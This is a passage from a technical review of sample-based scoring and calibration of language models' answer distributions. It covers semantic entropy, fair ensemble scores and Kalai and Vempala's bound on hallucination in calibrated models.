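The logarithmic score is not a polynomial, so no mark based on a fixed number of samples can equal it on average. If an evaluator draws ten answers and gives a mark from −20 to 0 depending on how many are right, the average mark can never fall below −20, but the logarithm of q(a*) falls without limit as q(a*) approaches zero. Making the lowest mark minus infinity doesn't help, because any model with some chance of being wrong ten times in a row would then average minus infinity.

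The evaluator can avoid this problem by not fixing the number of samples in advance. If she samples until the first correct answer and records −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) after *m* wrong ones, the average score is exactly ln q(a*). For example, a model that first succeeds on its fourth attempt scores −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about −1.83. The method takes 1/q(a*) samples on average, which is a hundred for a fact that the model gets right 1% of the time. If the model never gives the correct answer, the sampling never ends.

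Shannon entropy has the same problem as the logarithmic score. The register's matching distribution has an entropy of 1.03, but the entropy of the frequencies in a batch of two samples is either 0 or 0.69, and averages 0.43. Collision counts cannot replace entropy either. Gates gives the example of two distributions, with probabilities (½, ½, 0) and (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), that both have a collision probability of ½ but have entropies of about 0.69 and 0.87.

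### BrierLM

Shao and colleagues needed a score based on samples because their model does not produce token probabilities. It compresses several tokens into one list of numbers, generates the next such list directly, and then decodes it into text. They could not use perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, because it requires the probability of the text that actually follows.

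Their replacement, BrierLM, draws two continuations and compares them with each other and with the real text. It does this for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, counting a sequence as correct only if every token matches. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four resulting Brier scores (the fourth root of their product), multiplied by 100.

To test BrierLM, the researchers trained ordinary language models, for which they could also compute cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the real text. Across models and stages of training, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of −0.966 and a rank correlation of −0.991. The correlations are negative because lower cross-entropy is better, while higher BrierLM is better. Using two samples per position, BrierLM ranked these models almost exactly as cross-entropy did using their full probabilities.

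This is good evidence that the estimator works at scale, but it comes from predicting running text. BrierLM requires exact matches between tokens, so it would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. A score for factual answers has to count them as the same answer.

### Deciding when two answers agree

The most widely used procedure comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The paper sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by two-way entailment, which means that each answer implies the other, given the question. The question is included because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judged entailment.

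The procedure takes the answers in order and compares each one with the first member of each existing group. It adds the answer to a group whose first member matches, or starts a new group if none does. Discrete semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares of answers in each group. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is about 0.90 nats.

Because semantic entropy needs no reference answer, it is useful for flagging doubtful answers while a system is running, but it also gives ten identical answers a score of zero whether they are right or wrong. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, this happened on 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. The Brier estimate uses the true answer and would be −1 in those cases.

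McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that discrete semantic entropy, like ordinary entropy, comes out too low when estimated from small samples. They adjust it using an estimate of how many meanings the model can produce, including ones that haven't appeared yet.

#### Judgements that don't fit together

Grouping assumes that matching is transitive, meaning that if answer 1 matches answer 2 and answer 2 matches answer 3, then answer 1 matches answer 3. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a judge's verdicts may not be transitive. For example, a lenient judge might match "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although the two dates contradict each other.

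The order of the answers then affects the result. If "1998" comes first, all three answers join its group, and the estimated collision probability is 1. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it but "3 March 1998" starts a new group, and the estimate is ⅓. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) instead applies spectral clustering, which uses all the pairwise verdicts together, so one mistaken verdict matters less.

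A stricter judge may instead separate answers whose differences are unimportant. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Their method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and reported uncertainty, though the distinction probably didn't matter to anyone asking.

#### Errors by the judge

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tests common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Models trained to detect entailment gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." A general sentence encoder, which compares texts as vectors (lists of numbers), gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, because it responded mainly to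 their shared topic and wording.

A judge's matching mistakes can push the Brier estimate in either direction. If the judge fails to match two copies of the same wrong answer, the pair's mark rises from −1 to 0. If it treats two different wrong answers as the same, the pair's mark falls from 0 to −1. For example, if a model always gives the same wrong answer in varying words and the judge misses a fifth of the matches, the estimate will settle at −0.8 instead of −1, no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

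Some judges do much better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups, which is less serious for a score of factual claims than confusing two facts.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can try to correct for them, but this can require many more answers. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions whose answers have three possible meanings, with judges whose error rates are known. If the evaluator could observe the meanings directly, the squared error of the entropy estimate would fall in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. It falls much more slowly when the judge's verdicts depend only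 weakly on meaning and its errors vary from one pair of answers to another. If the verdicts depend too weakly on meaning for the number of answers available, no method gives a reliable estimate.

#### Several acceptable answers

A question may also have more than one correct answer. *SePer* (2025) uses the example "Who did Einstein work with in 1933?" and treats every accepted name as the same event. Yu and colleagues likewise let the reference be a set of answers.

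The pairwise marks work only if all correct answers are put in one group. Otherwise, two different correct answers would each earn a point and lose nothing for agreeing, for a total of 2, when even a perfect model should score 1. The drawback of grouping is that the score ignores how the model divides its probability among the correct answers.

Wrong answers still need a grouping rule, and more than one may be reasonable. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, tells its judge to group answers that recommend the same drug or class of drugs. Another evaluator might count two drugs of the same class as different answers, which would lower the collision probability and raise the Brier score of a model that keeps recommending drugs from the wrong class. Models' scores are therefore comparable only if their answers were grouped by the same rule.

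### Numbers and long answers

For numerical answers, an evaluator can replace agreement with distance. The continuous ranked probability score does this, and it has a simple form in terms of samples:

loss = average distance from the truth − ½ × average distance between two samples

Lower scores are better. If the distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, this score is half the Brier score, which is therefore the special case in which every error is equally bad.

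Suppose the true year is 1900. If a model answers 1850 and 1855, the average distance from the truth is 47.5, and subtracting half of the 5 years between the answers gives a loss of 45. If it answers 1898 twice, the loss is 2. The Brier estimate would rank the first pair higher, with 0 against −1. As with the Brier marks, only the average over many pairs is meaningful, and individual results can look strange. For example, the answers 1800 and 2000 give a loss of 0, because they are as far apart as they can be for their average distance from 1900.

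The energy score extends this to vectors, using the straight-line distance between them. It is a kernel score, one of a family of scores built on a measure of similarity between outcomes. Shao and colleagues train their model with it, drawing eight samples at each step. In principle, an evaluator could score long answers the same way after turning each into a vector, but the score would only be as good as the vectors. With an encoder like the one Hoche and colleagues tested, a fluent paragraph with the wrong date would get nearly the same vector as one with the right date.

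Breaking a long answer into separate facts avoids this. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and measured how much those answers and the original claim varied in meaning. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, since one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. An evaluator with reference answers could use the sampled answers to compute a Brier estimate for each question.

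### The precedent of weather forecasting

Weather services have long dealt with forecasts that exist only as samples. They run a model many times under slightly different conditions, and the results, called an ensemble, represent the range of possible weather. Each run takes a lot of computation, so ensembles are often small.

Meteorologists had the same problem as an evaluator who uses observed frequencies. The standard sample version of the continuous ranked probability score averages over all pairs of ensemble members, including each member paired with itself. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that this is biased for finite ensembles and rewards overconfident forecasts. "Fair" scores, which the paper credits to Ferro (2014), leave out the self-pairs by dividing by M × (M − 1) instead of M², where M is the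 number of members. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair versions of this score and the Brier score to compare ensembles of different sizes.

The correction is not always appropriate. Google DeepMind's *GenCast* (2023) kept the traditional score, partly to avoid assuming that the fixed-size ensembles it drew on could be enlarged. Similarly, if a language model product always shows users five answers, the quality of those five may matter more to evaluators than the quality of the distribution they are drawn from.

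Fair scores also require independent samples. Separate requests to a language model normally produce them, but asking for five answers in a single reply does not, because the earlier answers can influence the later ones.

The fair score has another problem, which resembles the case of four correct answers and one wrong one. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) notes that when all forecasts in an ensemble but one equal the observed value, the fair score does not depend on the last forecast, however absurd it is. The paper describes an "almost fair" score that mixes in a little of the standard version, which introduces a small bias but makes the score depend on that last forecast.

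The logarithmic score has been harder to correct. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction, but it is fair only for forecasts that follow a bell curve. Without the correction, the logarithmic score favours ensembles that are too spread out, the opposite of the error in the ranked probability score.

### How many samples does it take?

Scoring the distribution for a single question often takes more samples than evaluators draw. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the variance of an accuracy estimated from *k* samples as p(1 − p)/k, where *p* is the true accuracy. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 points with a hundred. Gates shows that the error of the collision estimate is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about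 four times as many.

For the person from C in the register, whose true Brier score is 0.02, the standard error of the estimate is 0.84 with two samples, 0.32 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred. Ten samples are too few to reliably tell this case from one with a score of 0.3, and measuring very rare answers takes far more. Farquhar and colleagues still used ten, as did Pawar and colleagues by default, and Yu and colleagues used eight in training.

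Estimating an average score over many questions takes far fewer samples per question. In a large register with the same proportions, two answers for each of 500 people would estimate the average Brier score with a standard error of about 0.037. Ten answers per person would reduce this to 0.017. Dividing the same total of 1,000 answers among 100 people, with ten each, would give about 0.039, slightly worse than two answers each for 500 people. An evaluator who only wants to compare models overall can therefore use just two samples per question, provided the estimate is unbiased.

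Comparing the answers also takes computation. Ten samples make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and checking entailment in both directions takes two judgements per pair. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group saves most of this work when there are few groups. Hoche and colleagues instead trained an encoder to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. The encoder processes each answer once, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation. It improved existing measures of uncertainty in 120 of 126 tests.

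## Are models' answer distributions calibrated?

To test calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues sample a model's answers repeatedly on a large set of questions with known answers. For each question, they record the semantic confidence (the top answer's share of the samples) and whether that answer is right. A model is confidence-calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, the top answer is right on a fraction *c* of the questions with that confidence.

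The test covers only the top answer. In the register of 100 people, a model that puts 0.5 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.4 on C would pass because A is right half the time, even though the true proportions of B and C are 0.3 and 0.2. The Brier loss includes this mistake as a calibration error of 0.08. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect from a language model, and infeasible to measure when a question has many possible answers.

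### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The evaluator sorts the questions into bins by confidence, calculates how often the top answer is right in each bin, and draws a point for each. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. A made-up set of 200 questions might give these three points:

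| Confidence | Questions | Top answer right | Accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | Below the diagonal |
| 0.6 | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | On the diagonal |
| 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | Above the diagonal |

The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the questions. Here it is 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The gap between mean confidence (64.5%) and overall accuracy (59%) is only 5.5 points, because overconfidence in one bin partly cancels underconfidence in another.

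The error also depends on where the evaluator puts the bin edges. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this by replacing the bins with a moving average that gives the most weight to questions with similar confidence.

Small samples also tend to overstate the probability of the top answer, because an answer often comes out on top partly by chance. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, and about 56% of fifty. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compare this bias to the winner's curse in auctions. To correct for it, they pick the top answer using half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. This can make the estimate too low, because the top answer in the first half sometimes isn't the most probable one.

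### Over 650 tests of open models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were "instruct" models, trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that OpenAI chose because they were hard for its models).

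Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style, which was a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) step-by-step reasoning. The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each set and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. They ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

| Model and answer style | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | Well calibrated on all four sets |
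| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on both maths sets |
| Instruct model, direct answer | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can therefore get most of a hard question set wrong and still be calibrated, provided its answers vary enough from sample to sample.

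Instruct models differ from base models in many ways, so the researchers also compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example responses, and a version then trained with direct preference optimization to favour the responses that raters preferred. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, although this comparison covers only one family of models.

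Base models that reason step by step are underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. If the right answer appears in 60% of the samples for every question, the most common answer is always right but has a confidence of only 60%. The diagram shows this as underconfidence, even though a single sample is still wrong 40% of the time.

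### Why might next-token training calibrate whole answers?

Base models learn by reducing cross-entropy, the negative of the logarithmic score, on one token at a time. This training doesn't explicitly teach them to give each answer the right probability, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model's loss would be easy to reduce further.

Suppose a model's top answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. On those questions, the model could lower the probability of the top answer to 60%, across all its wordings, and raise everything else in proportion. This would reduce its average loss per question by

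0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

To make this change, the model only has to detect when its confidence is 70% and apply the same correction each time, without identifying which of its answers are wrong. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind can reduce its loss.

The other two steps of the argument are less certain. One is the assumption that training on large amounts of text finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work proves a weaker version of that assumption.

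The other step concerns when the correction is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it may have to adjust the probability of opening with "The" or "It's". To do this correctly, it needs to estimate how likely each opening is to lead to its top answer. The researchers prove that if a model can make such estimates throughout its response, a small addition to the network is enough to apply the correction, but they do not prove that training will produce this addition.

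A model can plausibly predict its own answer about the capital of France before it starts writing, but it usually can't predict the result of a long calculation, because step-by-step reasoning is meant to reach answers the model couldn't give immediately. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons. The theory also doesn't predict calibration after preference training, because that training doesn't minimise cross-entropy or any other strictly proper score.

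To test this, the researchers took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small add-on for each answer style on GSM8K. The add-on had to produce the model's final answers directly from the question, with the same frequencies as the model. The worse the add-on did, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be. The test required no answer key, so in principle it could detect poor calibration on questions that nobody has answered yet. However, the comparison had only 15 data points, and most of those with large errors came from step-by-step reasoning, so it supports the explanation for reasoning better than it supports a general rule.

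### Commercial models since 2024

Commercial chatbots have usually had extensive training after the base stage, so the good results for base models may not apply to them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran one of the first large tests in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA. They asked four of the company's models each question 100 times at temperature 1. For all four, more frequent answers were more often right. The early reasoning model o1-preview was the best calibrated, with the accuracy of its answers roughly matching their frequency.

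That seems to conflict with the later finding that extra training and reasoning harm calibration. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, which can split one answer into several groups and could hide some overconfidence. When they asked for confidence as a percentage, all the models overstated their confidence.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on five commercial models from early 2026. They drew 50 samples per question and used a language model to group the answers by meaning. Besides SimpleQA, they used PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error, both in percent, for the version of the test that measures confidence on a separate half of the samples.

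| Model | SimpleQA | PopQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 / 17.9 | 39.9 / 26.1 | 10.1 / 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2 / 34.5 | 50.5 / 38.9 | 20.5 / 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9 / 17.2 | 50.8 / 30.7 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9 / 34.9 | 40.9 / 30.2 | 6.9 / 58.4 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0 / 51.2 | 38.9 / 47.4 | 5.3 / 67.5 |

These errors are large, and on Humanity's Last Exam they must be mostly overconfidence. A model is underconfident when its accuracy exceeds its confidence, so a model that is right on 5% of the questions can be underconfident by at most 5 points on average. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.5% but was right 48.2% of the time. The winner's curse explains little of this, because measuring confidence on separate samples reduced the error by only 0.6 to 2 points.

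The models' stated confidence usually had a larger error than confidence estimated by counting their answers. In three of the 15 comparisons, stated confidence had the smaller error, including 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA. A model's stated confidence can thus be lower than its repeated answers suggest.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), another large test, used the older GPT-4.1 family. It analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a university course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often, and in one comparison 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

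Ding's results also suggest that reasoning doesn't always harm calibration. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its calibration error on GPQA fell from 0.30 to 0.22, because its accuracy rose while its average agreement hardly changed. Reasoning can therefore improve an overconfident model's calibration by making its answers more accurate.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who always reports the base rate is calibrated but uninformative, like the model that ignored the surnames in the register. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that always reports 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Its reliability diagram would have a single point, on the diagonal.

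Researchers often use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always reports 50% has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If a model halved all its confidences, its calibration would change but its AUROC would not, because the answers would stay in the same order. AUROC therefore can't detect overconfidence, although some papers, including the one by Cox and colleagues, call it a measure of calibration.

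Calibration is also an average, so it can hide errors in opposite directions. If a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 100 history questions and 100 sports questions, and gets 90 of the history questions and 50 of the sports questions right, it is perfectly calibrated on the combined set but underconfident about history and overconfident about sports. Hu and colleagues want calibration to become a standard part of benchmark reports, and separate figures for each subject would make those reports more useful.

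### Scattered guesses and persistent errors

A model can also repeat the same false answer in every sample. This is rare in a calibrated model, because answers with nearly 100% agreement are nearly always right, but it can still happen on particular topics. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because these questions aren't typical of models' training text. If that text mostly presents a myth as fact, a model may repeat the myth with great confidence and still be calibrated on ordinary trivia.

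Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that scattered and persistent errors do different kinds of harm. Their example is a medical question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the researchers reordered the options, which could confuse a doctor or let someone pick whichever answer they liked. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, so a doctor who repeated the question would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Uncertainty estimates can flag scattered errors, but persistent ones may require outside fact-checking or better training data.

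Larger models may mainly reduce scattered errors, which vary from sample to sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as persistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, scattered errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of persistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes answers vary less, so some of the persistent errors might vary at temperature 1.

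Methods that rely on disagreement among samples fail on persistent errors. In the same study, semantic entropy separated right answers from scattered errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for persistent errors its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Majority voting has the same weakness. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when leading models missed a question on the US law school admission test, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. Voting among the five samples corrected GPT-5's answers on only 18 of 1,037 questions. For a small model with more varied answers, voting corrected 98 answers but made 58 right answers wrong.

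Sampling a second model may help detect errors that more samples from the first would miss. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a persistent error. However, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.

### Does rewording a question measure the same thing?

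Ganesh and colleagues measured consistency by changing the prompt instead of drawing new samples. They used multiple-choice questions and counted as the answer the option whose text the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the options, shuffled the examples in the prompt or paraphrased the text. They tested 16 older open models on eight benchmarks.

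They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead to different choices, and by self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice on a given question. Self-consistency is therefore a collision probability across prompts instead of samples. They call an answer persistent across prompts if this probability is at least 0.8. With two competing answers, that means the model must choose one of them under at least about 89% of the prompts.

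On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. Yet Llama2-13B-Chat changed its choice on 60.5% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31.0%. Several other models also exceeded 50%. A question counts as ambiguous even if 19 of 20 prompts lead to the same choice, in which case two randomly chosen prompts would agree about 90% of the time. The share of ambiguous questions can therefore be much higher than the rate at which two prompts disagree.

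On TruthfulQA, ambiguity was only about 17% to 23% for the largest models in each family, and most errors were persistent. Models gave many more scattered answers on Med-HALT. They can therefore have similar accuracy on the two benchmarks while repeating misconceptions on TruthfulQA and often guessing on Med-HALT. Some correct answers were also unstable, so the share of questions that models answered both correctly and consistently was well below their accuracy.

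Rewording a question and resampling the answer can give different results about which answers are stable. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 51% and B 49%, however the question is worded. Repeated samples will split almost evenly, but a test that rewords the question and always takes the more probable option will get A every time and count it as persistent. Another model might put 95% on whichever option comes first. Nearly all its samples will be the same while the order is fixed, but rewording the question by shuffling the options will change its choice.

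Cox and colleagues combined both methods by paraphrasing questions and sampling several answers to each version. They then split the total variation into the part within each wording and the part between wordings. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, sampling one wording 12 times gave an AUROC of 0.835, while sampling four wordings three times each gave 0.874, so an answer to a new wording was more informative than another answer to the same one.

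The benefit was much smaller for a base model. On the same questions, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version of Llama 2, and from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version. The chat model's confidence on a single prompt thus depended partly on the question's wording. Wording also affected the base model. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings made up 34% of the base model's variation and 38% of the chat model's, compared with about 17% for a model unaffected by wording.

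Both tests miss some errors. The people who collected Ding's data wrote their own prompts, and GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who tried them, usually two or three per question. An evaluator could find those errors only by checking the answers against an outside source.

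## Does a perfectly calibrated generator still state falsehoods?

Yes, and its error rate follows directly from its answer distribution. When the true answers to a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart follow the model's own distribution, its single-sample accuracy equals the collision probability, so

probability of a false answer = 1 − collision probability

In the register of 100 people, where both are 0.38, 62% of the sampled answers are false.

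Birthdays are a more extreme case. If a model has no information about when someone was born, and birthdays are spread evenly over 365 dates, the calibrated distribution gives each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities match how often each date is right, yet 99.7% of the model's answers are false. An overconfident model that always answers "1 January" does no better, since it is also right once in 365 times. To give fewer false answers, the model has to learn something about the person or decline to answer.

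### A bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a rate that its developers can estimate from the training data. They consider a model that generates statements unprompted after training on *n* documents drawn at random from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one fact and no errors.

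Some true statements from the source will be missing from the training data. To estimate how often a new document would contain one, Kalai and Vempala use a method of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one training document at random, its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared exactly once. The number of facts that appear exactly once, which researchers call monofacts, divided by *n* therefore estimates how often the next document will contain a new fact.

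Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, for each probability *z*, the statements to which the model gives probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in the source. This definition compares the model's output with the text it learned from, whereas a reliability diagram compares confidence with correctness.

The argument then runs as follows. New documents contain unseen facts at about the monofact rate, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements at least about that much probability in total. But the training data offer no way to tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the possible training sets,

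hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability the model has put in the wrong place. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and for random variation in the training sample. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007.

No general lower bound can be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that states a random unseen claim with probability equal to the monofact rate and otherwise repeats a random fact from its training data. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the monofact rate.

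### From generating statements to classifying them

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid. Half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random from all possible errors. Any language model can be used for this task by labeling a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

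The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each corresponds to errors in generation. Suppose it accepts a fraction *f* of the possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them at a total rate of more than *f*. Suppose it also rejects a fraction *r* of valid text because the model gives that text a low probability. If the model is calibrated at this threshold, low-probability statements also make up a fraction *r* of its own output, and nearly all of them are errors because there are so few valid statements to choose from. The model's error rate is therefore at least about *f* + *r*. The misclassification rate is half of that, since each kind of mistake affects only half of the test:

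error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The miscalibration term δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The preprint also extends the theory to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In its example, 20% of the birthday facts in the training set appear exactly once, so about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For each of these people, a calibrated model spreads its probability over 365 dates, so every date falls below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects true and false dates alike, and misses 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. Doubling this gives an error rate of at least about 20%.

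The exact guarantee also depends on N, the number of training examples. In the birthday case it is

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With δ at zero, this comes to 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for a million, because the allowance for chance is generous. The paper also proves that, with 100 million examples, an efficient method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

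The 20% is an average over questions in the same proportions as in the training data, where famous people come up often. A user who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

### What the miscalibration term allows

A model could avoid all errors in this example by repeating the birthdays it has seen and otherwise saying "I don't know". All of its output would lie above the threshold, but only 80% of the training text would, so δ would be 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that avoids them uses a database of answers and a calculator, and declines every other question.

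Base models should have a small δ for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give for calibrated confidence. Scaling the probabilities of everything above the threshold up or down changes a model's cross-entropy loss at a rate of δ, so a model with a large δ could easily lower its loss by rescaling them. The bound requires calibration only at this threshold.

The model that repeats known birthdays and declines the rest would look perfectly calibrated on a reliability diagram of the questions it answers, since it would be fully confident and always right. The theorem therefore shows that reproducing the distribution of text leads to falsehoods when much of that text reports facts nobody could infer from the rest, but not that well-founded confidence does.

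Other kinds of miscalibration do not necessarily help. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it states something absent from its training data. A model that spreads this probability over many new statements will mostly produce falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a few has no way to pick the true ones. If the number of facts is at most a millionth of the number of unseen statements, their bound gives a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability on new statements falls on falsehoods. Collecting more data does not improve this ratio, although it may make the model less likely to say anything new.

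### Facts outside the theorem

These results concern arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has seen. Kalai and Vempala contrast them with systematic facts such as 17 < 252395, which a model can get right by learning a rule, and they see no statistical reason for errors on those. Counting letters also follows a rule, so this part of the theory does not cover the wrong counts of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute those errors to a model poorly suited to the task, and report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably.

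The bound also gives little information about facts that appear many times. Academic works usually appear on several web pages, including CVs and publication indexes, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references probably have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. The same may be true of the false titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation.

Real training data contain errors, which models can repeat, so assuming perfect data probably makes the bound too low. Other simplifications could make it too high. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several related facts. They also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, but if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state what someone ate on a day that no document mentions.

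### Experiments with monofacts

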